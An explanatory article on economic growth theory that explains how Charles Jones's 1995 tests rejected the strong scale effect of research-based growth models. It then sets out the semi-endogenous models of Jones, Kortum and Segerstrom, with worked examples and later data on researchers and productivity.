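# Charles Jones's 1995 test of research-based growth models and the origin of semi-endogenous growth theory

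## What growth models predicted before 1995

Semi-endogenous growth theory tries to explain why income per person keeps rising in rich countries. In this theory, growth comes from deliberate research, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and so ultimately on population growth. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to correct a group of models that other economists had built around 1990. In those models, the growth rate depends on the amount of research a country does, so a government that pays for more research gets permanently faster growth. Jones found that this prediction did not fit the record of rich countries since the Second World War, and he changed one parameter in the models.

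### Technical progress from outside the model

An hour of work in the United States in 1990 produced about ten times as much, by value, as an hour a century earlier. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) begins from that figure. Part of the rise comes from more machines and buildings per worker. Economists measure the rest as growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to combined inputs of labour and capital. They subtract the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output, and treat what is left as technical progress. If output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 2% a year, and capital earns a third of income, then capital accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the growth and TFP for the other 1.3.

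When economists first computed this leftover, known as TFP, it accounted for most growth. Looking back on these early calculations in *Search for the Sources of Growth*, the economic historian Moses Abramovitz put TFP's share at 90% of the growth in net output per head and 80% of the growth in output per hour. Later work attributed more growth to labour and capital, but much growth still had no explanation apart from better technology.

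Robert Solow had built the standard model of growth in 1956. In one common form of it, output Y comes from capital K and labour L, and labour becomes more effective as the level of technology A rises:

Y = K^(1−α) (AL)^α

Here α is labour's share of income, about two thirds. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. If A stayed constant, capital per worker would rise until new investment was only enough to maintain it, and income per worker would then stop growing. A country that saves more ends up richer, but after some years it grows no faster than before. Economists call this a level effect, and a lasting change in the growth rate a growth effect.

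In Solow's model, lasting growth in income per worker comes only from growth in A, which Solow took as given for convenience. He knew that technical change might respond to economic conditions, as the historical essay *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* notes. In *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, Romer (1994) remarked that he knew of no economist who had seriously defended the idea that technology improves merely because time passes.

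In the 1980s, some economists explained long-run growth within their models by dropping diminishing returns to capital. In these AK models, output is proportional to a broad capital stock of machines, skills and knowledge, so a higher investment rate permanently raises growth. Romer objected that the models wrongly treat knowledge as an ordinary input, like a machine.

### Ideas as an input

Economists call a good nonrival when any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Designs, chemical formulas and software are nonrival. Many factories can use the same lathe design at once, though each needs its own lathe. Romer distinguished ideas from skills. The ability to add belongs to a particular person, who cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it. Skills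 are also lost when their owner dies, while a theorem or a blueprint remains, so the stock of ideas can grow without limit.

A patent or encryption lets the owner of a design keep others from using it, even though their use would take nothing away from anyone else.

Romer illustrated how nonrivalry affects production with a firm that makes hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer wrote "trillion" instead of "million", but the error doesn't affect the ratios.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles output to 4 million megabytes without a second design. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, two factories and 200 workers would produce 6 million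 megabytes. Doubling every input, including engineering time, would therefore triple output.

In general form, with X for labour and capital together and A for the stock of ideas:

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)

Doubling labour and capital doubles output, and doubling ideas as well more than doubles it. Economists call this property increasing returns to scale.

Perfect competition cannot hold if someone must pay for ideas. If every worker and machine earns exactly what it adds to output, wages and the return on capital use up all output, leaving nothing for the inventor. Romer therefore gave the inventors in his model patents. The owner of a design sells the good for more than it costs to make, and the profit pays for the research. The patent covers only production, so anyone may study the design and use what they learn in the next invention.

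Increasing returns also tie income to population. Jones (2004) explained this in *Growth and Ideas* by contrasting ideas with capital. Output per person depends on capital per person because people have to share machines, but it depends on the total stock of ideas because everyone can use the same idea at once. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone benefits from what each of them finds. Once ideas enter production, some link between the size of an economy and its income per person is almost unavoidable, though its strength depends on how research works.

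### The research equation

Romer published his model in 1990, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman theirs in 1991, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt theirs in 1992. These first-generation models differ in their details. In Romer's, A is a count of designs for different capital goods, while in models of the other type better versions of a product replace older ones and A stands for quality. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, reduced them all to the same pair of equations:

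Y = K^(1−α) (A L_Y)^α

Ȧ/A = δ L_A

The production function is the same as in Solow's model above, except that only L_Y of the L workers in the labour force make goods. The other L_A are researchers. Ȧ is the flow of new ideas, so Ȧ/A is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, and δ measures researchers' productivity. According to the research equation, a given number of researchers raises the stock by the same percentage every year, however large it is.

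Let s be the share of the labour force in research, so that L_A = sL. On a balanced growth path, a long-run state in which every variable grows at a constant rate, s does not change and ideas grow at the rate δsL. The production function then gives the growth of output per worker: it equals (1−α) times the growth of capital per worker plus α times the growth of A. Since capital and output grow at the same rate on the balanced path, this holds only if output per worker grows exactly as fast as A. Long-run growth is therefore

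g = δsL

Suppose a country has 100 million workers, 1% of them in research, and each million researchers add 2% a year to the stock of ideas. Income per worker then grows at 2% a year. If a research subsidy raises the share of workers in research to 1.5%, growth rises to 3% and stays there. Moving half a per cent of the workforce out of production lowers output by roughly a third of one per cent at the start. But the faster growth makes income about 60% higher after fifty years than it would have been without the subsidy, and more than two and a half times as high after a century.

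In Solow's model, government policy cannot change the long-run growth rate. In Romer's model, a subsidy to research employment raises it, though a subsidy to investment in machines does not. Romer also had reasons to think that markets do too little research: an inventor earns nothing from the help a design gives to later inventors, and even a monopolist captures only part of what the design is worth to its users. Research was one of many possible determinants of long-run growth. By Jones's count, Grossman and Helpman's review of the literature listed at least ten, including investment rates, export shares, property rights and regulation.

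The formula multiplies s by the labour force L, so with s fixed, doubling the labour force doubles the growth rate. If the same country had 200 million workers, with 1% still in research, it would have two million researchers and grow at 4%. Jones noted that the effect is even larger in the full models, because a larger labour force raises the return to research and so raises s too. Economists now call this the strong scale effect, in which a larger population or research force permanently raises the growth rate of income per person. Under a weak scale effect, it raises the level of income per person but not its long-run growth rate.

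At first the scale effect seemed attractive because it gave a new argument for trade. Romer compared two identical closed economies with the same two economies fully integrated. The integrated economy devotes a larger share of its human capital to research and grows faster, so opening a border raises the growth rate in addition to providing the usual gain in income. As evidence, he cited the historian Kenneth Sokoloff's work on the early nineteenth-century United States, where patenting rose sharply in counties that a new canal or a dredged river had connected to wider markets. This finding supports a link from market size to inventive effort, but it does not establish that more inventors make productivity grow faster.

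The first-generation models do not allow the labour force to grow, and the difficulty appears once it does. If the labour force in the example grows by 1% a year, it doubles about every 70 years, and the growth rate of income per worker rises from 2% a year at the start to 4% after 70 years and 8% after 140. Jones (1998) concluded in *Growth* that, in general, exponential population growth makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. The economy never settles on a balanced growth path.

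Unlike the pair of equations, Romer's version treats what researchers supply as human capital, meaning education and training, and growth depends on its total amount rather than the number of people. This is why he thought that China and India, despite their large populations, still stood to gain from trade with better-educated countries. This difference does not prevent the acceleration. Romer held total human capital fixed, largely for technical reasons, and argued that it must eventually reach a ceiling in a stationary population. But while the population is growing, total human capital can keep rising even if schooling per person has reached a limit.

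He wrote that both total human capital and the share of it in research were surely higher than at any earlier time. He saw this as a possible reason why growth was faster in the twentieth century than ever before, not as a problem for his model. Research effort and growth did both rise over the centuries. Jones used postwar data to test whether the relation also held over decades.

### Why past ideas enter in proportion

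The strong scale effect depends on one feature of the research equation, which is easier to see in a more general form:

Ȧ = δ L_A A^φ

The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the existing stock of ideas helps (above 0) or hinders (below 0) the discovery of new ones. Setting φ to 1 and dividing by A gives the equation of the first-generation models. The assumption that φ equals 1 is harder to spot in the models with rising product quality. Jones explained that in those models each researcher makes a constant number of discoveries, but every discovery raises productivity by a constant percentage, so discoveries keep getting bigger in absolute terms.

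Romer was open about the assumption. To argue that past ideas help research, he compared two engineers with the same years of education, one working today and one a hundred years ago. Today's engineer is more productive because he or she can draw on an additional century of solved design problems. This is a good argument for a φ above zero, but not for a value of exactly 1. If the stock of ideas quadruples, an engineer produces four times as many new designs when φ is 1 and twice as many when φ is 0.5. The engineer is more productive in both cases, but with φ at 0.5 the same research staff adds only half as much percentage growth as before.

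Largely for convenience, Romer assumed that research productivity rises in exact proportion to A. He conceded that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He also worked out that growth would slow down if research productivity rose more slowly than A, because pay for skilled work in manufacturing rises in proportion to A and skilled people would leave research for manufacturing.

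He wrote that whether research opportunities are running out is "an empirical question that this kind of theory cannot resolve". He chose the proportional form because he saw no evidence from recent history that opportunities were diminishing. He added that assumptions about the far future matter very little for determining which variables influence growth. This is the weakest part of his defence, because the claim that a subsidy permanently raises growth is itself about the far future.

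In 1994, Romer explained why earlier theorists had avoided φ = 1. Kenneth Arrow and William Nordhaus, who both worked on the problem in the 1960s, knew that this value is a knife edge. With a constant number of researchers, growth fades to zero if φ is even slightly below 1, and the stock of ideas becomes infinite within a finite time if φ is slightly above 1. Romer had spent much of the 1980s on more complicated models without this defect. In some of them, growth stayed finite for values above 1 and could continue for a very long time for values a little below 1. He used φ = 1 as a simple approximation of these cases. The approximation is reasonable if the true value is close to 1, but if it is well below 1, the extra growth from a subsidy fades much sooner, and the model's predictions about policy are misleading as well as those about scale.

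Economists already computed TFP growth, and governments already published counts of the scientists and engineers engaged in research. In 1995, Jones used these data to compare the two sides of the research equation.

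## Jones's test of the models against the postwar record

The test grew out of the doctoral thesis that Jones wrote under the macroeconomist Olivier Blanchard at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and submitted in 1993. Both the thesis and the paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in May 1995 were titled *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*.

Suppose a model implies that a lasting change in some variable, such as the investment rate or the number of researchers, permanently changes the growth rate. If growth has shown no lasting change, the model can be right only if that variable has shown none either, or if another variable has cancelled its effect in a way the model can explain.

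Jones had good reason to doubt the models. Many of the variables that they linked to growth had changed a lot since the war, mostly in the direction that should raise it. Rich countries had opened up to trade and were investing more. Americans aged 25 and over averaged 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. Jones compared each country with its own past. Comparing countries with each other would have been a poor test of the scale effect, since a small country can grow quickly on ideas from larger ones.

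### A century of steady growth

Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who has figures for US income per person since 1880 and wants to forecast income for 1987. (He credited the exercise to David Weil, who credited Lawrence Summers.) The economist fits a straight line to the logarithm of income, which assumes a constant growth rate, and extends it by 58 years. The forecast is only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75% from 1929 to 1987. If growth after 1929 had been half a percentage point above the old trend, income in 1987 would have been about a third higher than the forecast.

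Formal tests supported the same conclusion. One estimated that in the United States, about a quarter of an unusually good or bad year carries over into the next year's growth, so almost nothing remains after three years. It firmly rejected the hypothesis that shocks to the growth rate are permanent. Another test looked for the year in which average growth was most likely to have shifted. The best candidate was 1933, but even then the evidence for a shift was far from statistically significant.

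A constant growth rate is an approximation. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones used a slightly longer period and put growth at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. Growth slowed from 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74% after 1970.

The evidence from other countries is less clear. Jones examined fourteen other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, from 1900 onwards. All fourteen grew faster on average in 1950–87 than in 1900–29, and the difference was statistically significant in Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The difference in Japan was about four percentage points. On its own, this looks like the lasting increase in growth that the models predict.

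Jones's explanation was recovery from the war, which had hit all six countries except Australia hard. Bombing and neglect had left factories and machines scarce, so each new one added a lot to output. The Marshall Plan also helped bring in capital. Growth of this kind should fade as a country rebuilds. Japan's growth rate fell by about 1.8 percentage points per decade between 1950 and 1988, and growth in Austria, France, Germany and Italy also slowed significantly. The United Kingdom fits the explanation less well, because its growth rate showed no downward trend after 1950.

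For the rest of the paper, Jones used only data from 1950 onwards, partly because the war had disturbed the longer series. None of the fourteen countries had a significant upward trend in growth in those years.

### Investment and the AK models

Jones tested the AK models' prediction about investment mainly on equipment, because earlier cross-country research had linked growth to machinery rather than buildings. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, equipment investment rose from just over 4% of GDP to over 7% in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Japan it rose from about 3.5% to over 9%. Growth did not rise in any of the five countries.

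The choice of equipment investment matters, since total investment rose less consistently and fell in Germany. But Jones found nothing that might have offset the rise in equipment investment. Schooling and openness to trade had also risen, and energy prices rose more slowly than consumer prices over the whole period, despite the jumps of 1973 and 1979.

Jones then estimated how long a lasting rise in the investment rate affects growth. The effect was negligible after about six years in his main estimates, and he put the upper limit at eight to ten years. A one-percentage-point rise in the investment rate left output per person 1.1% to 1.2% higher in the long run. Solow's model implies a gain of 1.3% to 2%, depending on capital's share of income, so the estimates look like Solow's level effect, but slightly smaller.

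The method assumes that the effect eventually ends and estimates only how long it lasts. Jones had first estimated a version without this assumption and found no sign of a permanent effect, though he did not publish those results. The short horizon matters because an effect lasting 25 or 30 years would have made the AK models a useful approximation even if they were not strictly correct.

### Researchers and productivity

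For the research-based models, Jones tested the research equation itself, Ȧ/A = δ L_A. In the models, this equation holds every year, whether or not the economy has reached a balanced growth path, so adjustment toward that path cannot explain a failure to fit the data. In the models' production function, TFP growth is a fixed fraction of the growth rate of ideas, equal to labour's share of income, so TFP growth should also rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

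To measure L_A, Jones used official counts of scientists and engineers engaged in research and development (R&D). The counts began in 1950 for the United States and in 1965 for France, Germany and Japan, and he chose these countries only because the data existed. The number in the United States grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s. In Japan it more than tripled, from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. (Jones mistakenly called this an increase of more than 300 percent, which would mean the number had more than quadrupled.) The French and German numbers also rose steeply.

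TFP growth did not rise with the number of researchers. Its estimated trend was negative in the United States, Germany, France and Japan, but statistically significant only in France and Japan. When Jones regressed TFP growth on the number of researchers, the estimated long-run effect was zero or negative, depending on the specification.

A worked example shows the size of the failure. Suppose 200,000 researchers made the stock of ideas grow by 2% a year in 1950. With δ constant, a million researchers should make it grow by 10% a year, which would raise TFP growth from about 1.3% to about 6.7%. If the number of researchers rose smoothly to a million by 1988, the stock of ideas would have multiplied more than sixfold over those 38 years, compared with roughly twofold at a steady 2%. No rich country's growth accelerated nearly this much.

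Jones's regressions gave the same result when he included lags to allow for a delay between research and its effect on productivity. Even with a ten-year delay, most of the postwar rise in research would have come early enough to affect growth by the 1980s. Errors in counting researchers could reconcile the models with the data only if they accounted for nearly the whole fivefold increase, because the equation allows no lasting growth in L_A if the growth rate is constant.

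### How much the imprecise growth data matter

Average growth rates are hard to measure precisely because booms and slumps move growth by several percentage points from one year to the next. Jones estimated that average US growth was only 0.1 points higher in 1950–87 than in 1880–1929. But the 95% confidence interval for this change runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points, so the data are compatible with a doubling of the growth rate, from about 1.8% to about 3.7%.

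This is a serious weakness if the case against the AK models rests on the US growth record alone. Total investment in the United States rose by only 1.6% of GDP between the early 1950s and the late 1980s. If the capital stock is worth three years of output, each extra percentage point of GDP invested adds a third of a percentage point to growth in an AK model. The predicted acceleration is then about half a percentage point, well inside the interval.

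The case against the AK models must rest on other evidence. In Japan, total investment rose from 16% to 30% of GDP while growth fell, although recovery from the war complicates the comparison. The estimates of how long investment affects growth are more useful because they draw on changes within many countries over nearly four decades.

The research-based models predict a larger change than the interval allows. The interval concerns average growth, so it should be compared with the average these models predict for 1950–87. Even if the United States already had as many researchers before 1929 as it did in 1950, the models imply that a smooth fivefold rise in their number after 1950 would have lifted average growth to about 4.5%, or 2.7 points above the earlier average. The country surely had fewer researchers before 1929, which makes the predicted increase larger still.

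The trend in growth gives a similar result. Jones's 95% interval for the US trend over 1880–1987 has an upper limit of 0.28 points per decade, or about 1.1 points over four decades, while growth in the worked example rises by eight points in that time. Jones could therefore call the rejection of the research-based models particularly strong even though his growth estimates were imprecise.

### Borders, spending and offsetting forces

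A more basic objection is that a country's growth need not depend on its own researchers. German firms, for example, use American inventions. If ideas cross borders quickly, a test that compares each country's productivity with its own research can mislead. Jones accepted that the right unit of analysis might be the whole OECD or even the world.

Jones replied that pooling the countries' researchers would not change the result. The number of researchers was growing exponentially in France, Germany, Japan and the United States, so the combined number was growing strongly too, and he found it hard to imagine that adding more countries would reverse this. Pooling does reduce the acceleration that the models predict for a country such as Japan, whose research force grew faster than the American one. But the models still predict that productivity growth will speed up in every country that shares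 the ideas, and it sped up in none of the four.

A count of people might also be the wrong measure of research, since it leaves out laboratories and equipment. Jones reported that real (inflation-adjusted) R&D spending gives a very similar picture. This answers the objection for models in which growth depends on the total amount of research. Some economists later argued that growth depends instead on research as a share of GDP or research per product, which requires a different model.

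The remaining possibility is that something offset the growth in research. In the worked example, the offsetting force would have to start at zero in 1950 and lower growth by eight percentage points by the late 1980s. A single shock, such as a jump in oil prices, could not do this, because the effect of research keeps getting larger. The force would also have to act in several countries at once. Jones thought such a force would be much harder to find for the research-based models than for the AK models, where it would only have to offset a modest rise in investment.

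Jones acknowledged that adding a continual decline in productivity from some outside cause could save the models, but he called this kind of ad hoc argument "intellectually unpleasant". The objection is reasonable, because an unexplained decline of the right size would make almost any growth model fit.

Still, the data imply that each researcher's percentage contribution to the stock of ideas fell. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises fivefold, that contribution must fall by four fifths. In Jones's alternative model, this fall follows from a value of φ below 1 and needs no outside cause.

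### The same series today

The number of researchers has kept rising. *R&D personnel in selected EU and OECD countries*, a table from the German research ministry (BMFTR) that uses OECD data, lists about 1.68 million researchers in the United States in 2022, up from 1.47 million in 2019. Japan had about 700,000 in 2023 and Germany 500,000. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one.

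They do not continue Jones's series exactly. The method for estimating US researchers changed in 1985, and totals before 2022 are partly based on OECD estimates, according to the OECD's notes in CEIC's *United States Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*. But a survey of companies leaves little doubt about the general scale. American businesses alone employed 1.4 million researchers in 2023, according to *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, from NCSES, the US government's centre for science and engineering statistics.

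The increase extends beyond a few large countries. The OECD (2026) reported that researchers rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of employment in its average member country between 2015 and 2024. Research spending is also rising in the United States. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* estimates it at $993 billion for 2024, before adjustment for inflation.

US productivity growth has shown no matching rise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP growth in private businesses outside farming averaged 0.9% a year from 1987 to 2025. It averaged 0.9% in 1990–2000, 1.3% in 2000–07, 0.6% in 2007–19 and 1.0% in 2019–25. Growth was 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025.

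These later decades are a weaker test than the ones Jones used. The number of US researchers has risen by roughly two thirds since the late 1980s, so the first-generation models predict that TFP growth would have risen from about 0.9% to about 1.5%. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, records a swing from 3.9% in 2021 to −1.1% in 2022, and a gap of half a point is easy to miss in a series that volatile. The gap is much larger over the whole period since 1950, because the US research force has grown roughly eightfold, which in the first-generation models would raise growth from 2% a year to 16%.

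## The semi-endogenous models of Jones, Kortum and Segerstrom

Jones did not dispute Romer's account of inventors who work for the profit from a patent. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept this structure almost unchanged. The paper appeared in August 1995, three months after the one containing his test. It changed the idea production function, the equation that gives the number of new ideas for a given research effort:

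Ȧ = δ L_A^λ A^φ, with φ < 1

First-generation models set φ to 1. In Jones's version, φ is the net effect of two opposing influences. Earlier ideas help researchers find new ones, as in Romer's comparison of two engineers a century apart. But researchers also tend to find the easiest ideas first, which leaves the harder ones for their successors. If the two influences cancel, φ is 0, and a researcher today makes as many discoveries a year as one a century ago.

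The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If ten laboratories race to make the same discovery, nine may add nothing to the stock of ideas. When λ is 1, there is no duplication and doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas, but when λ is 0.5, the same doubling produces only about 41% more.

Jones pointed out that the first-generation research equation has the same form as an AK model, with ideas in place of capital. A value of φ below 1 introduces diminishing returns, which have much the same consequences as diminishing returns to capital in Solow's model.

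### Why long-run growth depends on population growth

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of the stock of ideas:

Ȧ/A = δ L_A^λ / A^(1−φ)

On a balanced growth path this rate is constant, so the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of the number of researchers, and the bottom at (1−φ) times the growth rate of ideas, g_A. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a time but not forever, since the research share cannot exceed 100%. In the long run it therefore grows at the population growth rate n, so λn = (1−φ)g_A, and

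g_A = λn/(1−φ)

Output per worker grows at σ times this rate, where σ (sigma) is the percentage by which output per worker rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1%. In Jones's production function, σ is 1.

If φ is 1, the condition becomes λn = 0. This cannot hold while the population is growing, so growth accelerates without limit, as in the first-generation models.

The research share does not appear in the formula for g_A. A research subsidy can raise that share, and an investment subsidy can raise the capital stock, but neither changes λ, φ or n. Conventional policy therefore changes the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, which is why the theory is only semi-endogenous. Jones thought that explaining a century of steady American growth might require this result.

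Economists had linked long-run growth to population growth before Jones. He compared his result with Arrow's 1962 model of learning by doing, in which production generates knowledge with diminishing returns. Edmund Phelps obtained a similar result for research in 1966. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, noted that Nordhaus's 1969 model of invention also needed a growing population to sustain growth. In a 1985 model by Kenneth Judd, a given amount of research labour always yields the same number of new products, which corresponds to φ = 0. Jones's contribution was to show that this kind of model was needed to explain postwar data, and to add Romer's profit-seeking inventors to it.

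### What happens when research doubles

Suppose λ and σ are both 1, φ is 0.5 and the population grows by 1% a year. Long-run growth is then 1% divided by 0.5, or 2% a year. Now suppose a government permanently doubles the share of the workforce in research.

The flow of new ideas doubles at once, so the growth rate of A jumps to 4%. The denominator, the square root of A, then grows by 2% a year, while the number of researchers grows by only 1%, so the growth rate of A falls until it is back at 2%. By then A is four times as high as it would otherwise have been, because with φ at 0.5 the long-run stock of ideas is proportional to the square of the number of researchers.

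The last column of the table shows a first-generation model with a constant population, in which the same policy permanently raises growth from 2% to 4%.

| Years after the doubling | Growth of A (φ = 0.5) | A relative to no policy (φ = 0.5) | A relative to no policy (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.7% | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 69 | 2.7% | 2.3 | 4.0 |
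| 139 | 2.3% | 3.1 | 16 |
| Long run | 2.0% | 4.0 | no limit |

After ten years the two models differ by less than 2%, so a government planning only a decade ahead would draw nearly the same conclusions from either. After 139 years the gap is fivefold. The final gain also depends heavily on φ. Doubling research eventually doubles the stock of ideas if φ is 0, but raises it by only 41% if φ is −1.

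The value of 0.5 simplifies the arithmetic but does not fit the postwar record. The number of US researchers rose fivefold from 1950 to 1988, or about 4.2% a year. If ideas grew at a steady 2% then, (1−φ)/λ must be about 2.1. That means φ is about −1.1 if there is no duplication, or about 0 if λ is 0.5. These two trends alone cannot determine φ and λ separately, but long-run growth depends on them only through this ratio. With a ratio of 2.1, population growth of 1% a year supports long-run growth of only about 0.5%. The rest of the postwar growth came from a rising share of people in research, and that share has an upper limit. In his 2002 paper on the sources of American growth, Jones likewise took rising research intensity and schooling as signs that the US economy was far from its balanced growth path.

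If population growth stops and the number of researchers stays constant, growth gradually slows. In the example with φ at 0.5, it falls from 2% to 1% after a century and to 0.5% after three. The stock of ideas still grows without limit. It quadruples in the first hundred years, whereas with a growing population it would rise more than sevenfold.

### Kortum's search for better techniques

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Samuel Kortum also wanted to explain why the number of patents a year had stayed roughly constant while US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades. According to his 1994 working paper, domestic patent applications in the United States had shown little trend since the 1920s. Patents granted to residents were also flat in France, Germany and the United Kingdom between 1952 and 1990, though they rose in Japan. Kortum left out foreigners'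 patents in the United States, which were increasing rapidly, because most of them came from research done elsewhere.

Patents per dollar of real research spending had fallen in every US manufacturing industry for which Kortum had data, so a shift of research towards industries that patent little could not explain the whole decline. Using a different model, he had earlier concluded that part of the explanation must be that firms were patenting a smaller share of their inventions. But surveys of research managers did not support this, and in the search model he assumed that the share was constant.

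In that model, researchers draw ideas for better versions of a product at random from a fixed probability distribution. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. Suppose researchers have drawn 100 ideas so far. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one is the best, and earns a patent, is 1 in 100. The expected number of patents after I draws is therefore

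1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/I ≈ ln I + 0.58

This comes to about 5.2 patents after 100 draws, 7.5 after 1,000 and 9.8 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in draws adds 2.3 patents, so a steady flow of patents requires total draws to grow exponentially. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, total draws eventually grow at that rate too, and each product receives n new patents a year on average. At 3.6% a year, a product gets a new patent about every 28 years. This holds for any continuous distribution of ideas.

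The distribution does matter for productivity. When patents arrive at a constant rate, productivity grows at a constant rate only if the average patent brings the same percentage improvement however good the existing technique already is. Let P(x) be the chance that a new idea has a quality above x, where the lowest possible quality is 1. Given that an idea beats a technique of quality x, the chance that it is more than y times as good is P(xy)/P(x). For this to be the same at every x, it must equal its value at x = 1, which is P(y). So

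P(xy) = P(x)P(y)

Kortum proved that the only distributions with this property are Pareto distributions, which have the form

P(x) = x^(−1/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how common very good ideas are. If κ is 0.5, a quarter of all ideas have a quality above 2, and a quarter of those have a quality above 4. The average patent raises the logarithm of quality by κ, so productivity grows at the rate κn.

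This is a strong assumption about techniques that nobody has discovered yet. If a best possible technique existed, for example, improvements would get smaller and growth would fade even if the number of researchers kept rising. Jones later relaxed the assumption in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), which treats new ideas as combinations of old ones and shows that steady growth does not require a Pareto distribution if the number of draws rises as fast as the number of possible combinations.

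In Kortum's model, people keep doing research even though the chance of a patent keeps falling, because patents become more valuable. In a growing economy, the owner of a new technique can sell to more people. The value of a new patent, measured in wages, rises at rate n. This exactly offsets the rising cost of finding one, so a constant share of people choose research. Growth in skills per person would have the same effect as population growth. If neither grows, the cost of finding a patentable idea eventually exceeds its value, and research stops.

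### How well Kortum's model fits the numbers

Kortum calibrated the model on American data for 1957–89. The number of scientists and engineers in industrial research grew by 3.6% a year and manufacturing TFP by 2.0%, which implies a κ of 0.55. Using TFP growth for the whole private business sector, which was 1.3%, gives a κ of 0.36. These values reproduce the trends by construction, so Kortum checked them against the share of resources that goes into research. In 1989, research spending equalled about 3.3% of all employee compensation. With a κ of 0.36, the model predicts a share at least four times as high.

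Statistical studies of research and productivity pointed to a κ of 0.1 or less. With values this low, the model can match the research share, but industrial research then accounts for only 10% to 20% of productivity growth. Kortum suggested that the research share could also be small because imitators take much of the profit from inventions. In the model, patents lose their value only when a better invention arrives, which happens to 3.6% of them a year. But in Germany, owners stopped paying the renewal fee on more than 10% of older patents each year. If imitation accounts for the difference, a small research share is compatible with a high κ, and research could still be the main source of growth.

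Another problem with the 1994 version is that researchers learn nothing from earlier discoveries. The lecture note *Innovation as a search process* points out that real researchers stop looking among techniques that are already obsolete. In its alternative model, the worst idea a researcher can draw improves in proportion to the best technique in use. A constant number of researchers then sustains growth forever, but doubling their number doubles the growth rate, so the strong scale effect returns. In Kortum's 1997 version, the distribution of ideas does improve as research proceeds, but long-run growth still requires population growth.

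### Segerstrom's research races

Paul Segerstrom sought to explain the same flat patent counts and steady growth. Segerstrom (1998) modified a model by Grossman and Helpman in which firms race to invent the next, better version of each product. The winner takes over the market until another firm improves on its version. The expected number of innovations per product per year is

I = aL_I/X

where L_I is the number of researchers, a is their productivity and X is an index of how difficult research has become. Segerstrom assumed that X grows at the rate μI, so that difficulty rises faster when firms do more research. For I to stay constant, X must grow as fast as the number of researchers, which in the long run grows at rate n. Hence μI = n, and

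I = n/μ

If each innovation multiplies a product's quality by q, average quality grows at (n/μ) ln q. With n at 1% and μ at 0.1, each product improves once every ten years on average, and a q of 1.22 gives growth of 2% a year. A research subsidy raises I at first, but difficulty then rises faster than the number of researchers until I returns to n/μ.

Chol-Won Li (1998) raised two objections in a comment with the same title as Segerstrom's paper, *Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects*. The first was that research difficulty, X, depends on research effort whether or not the research succeeds. If firms try for years to improve a computer chip and fail, the model makes the same project even harder. Li thought this reversed cause and effect, since hard projects cause failures. Kortum's model avoids the problem because the chance of beating the best technique depends only on how good that technique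 is. The objection matters less for overall growth, because successes across many industries are proportional to effort. Li's own version, in which only successes raise difficulty, also has an innovation rate proportional to n.

Li's second objection was that rising difficulty alone does not remove the scale effect. In his version, each success makes the next improvement to the same product harder, but progress in other industries makes it easier. The exponent φ measures the strength of this help. If φ is 1, the help fully offsets the rising difficulty, and an economy with a larger population again grows faster. The scale effect disappears only if the rising difficulty outweighs the help, which requires φ to be below 1, as in Jones's model.

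### What the models share and where they differ

The models of Kortum and Segerstrom can both be written as Jones's equation with λ equal to 1. In Kortum's 1994 model, productivity is proportional to the total number of past draws raised to the power κ, which makes φ equal to 1 − 1/κ. This is always negative, because earlier ideas become harder to beat and don't help researchers find better ones. With a κ of 0.55, φ is about −0.8. In Segerstrom's model, φ is 1 − μ/ln q. The numbers in the example above give a φ of 0.5, so doubling research would have the same effects in his model as in the table. In all three models, long-run growth is proportional to population growth, and the scale effect is weak.

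The three models differ in how they account for the patent record. If A in Jones's model is a count of designs, as it is in Romer's, then when A grows by 2% a year, the number of new designs each year also grows by 2%. Patent counts should then rise too, unless each patent covers more designs than before. In the models of Kortum and Segerstrom, each patent represents a percentage improvement, so a constant number of patents a year is enough for steady growth. The flat patent counts in the period Kortum studied fit these two models better.

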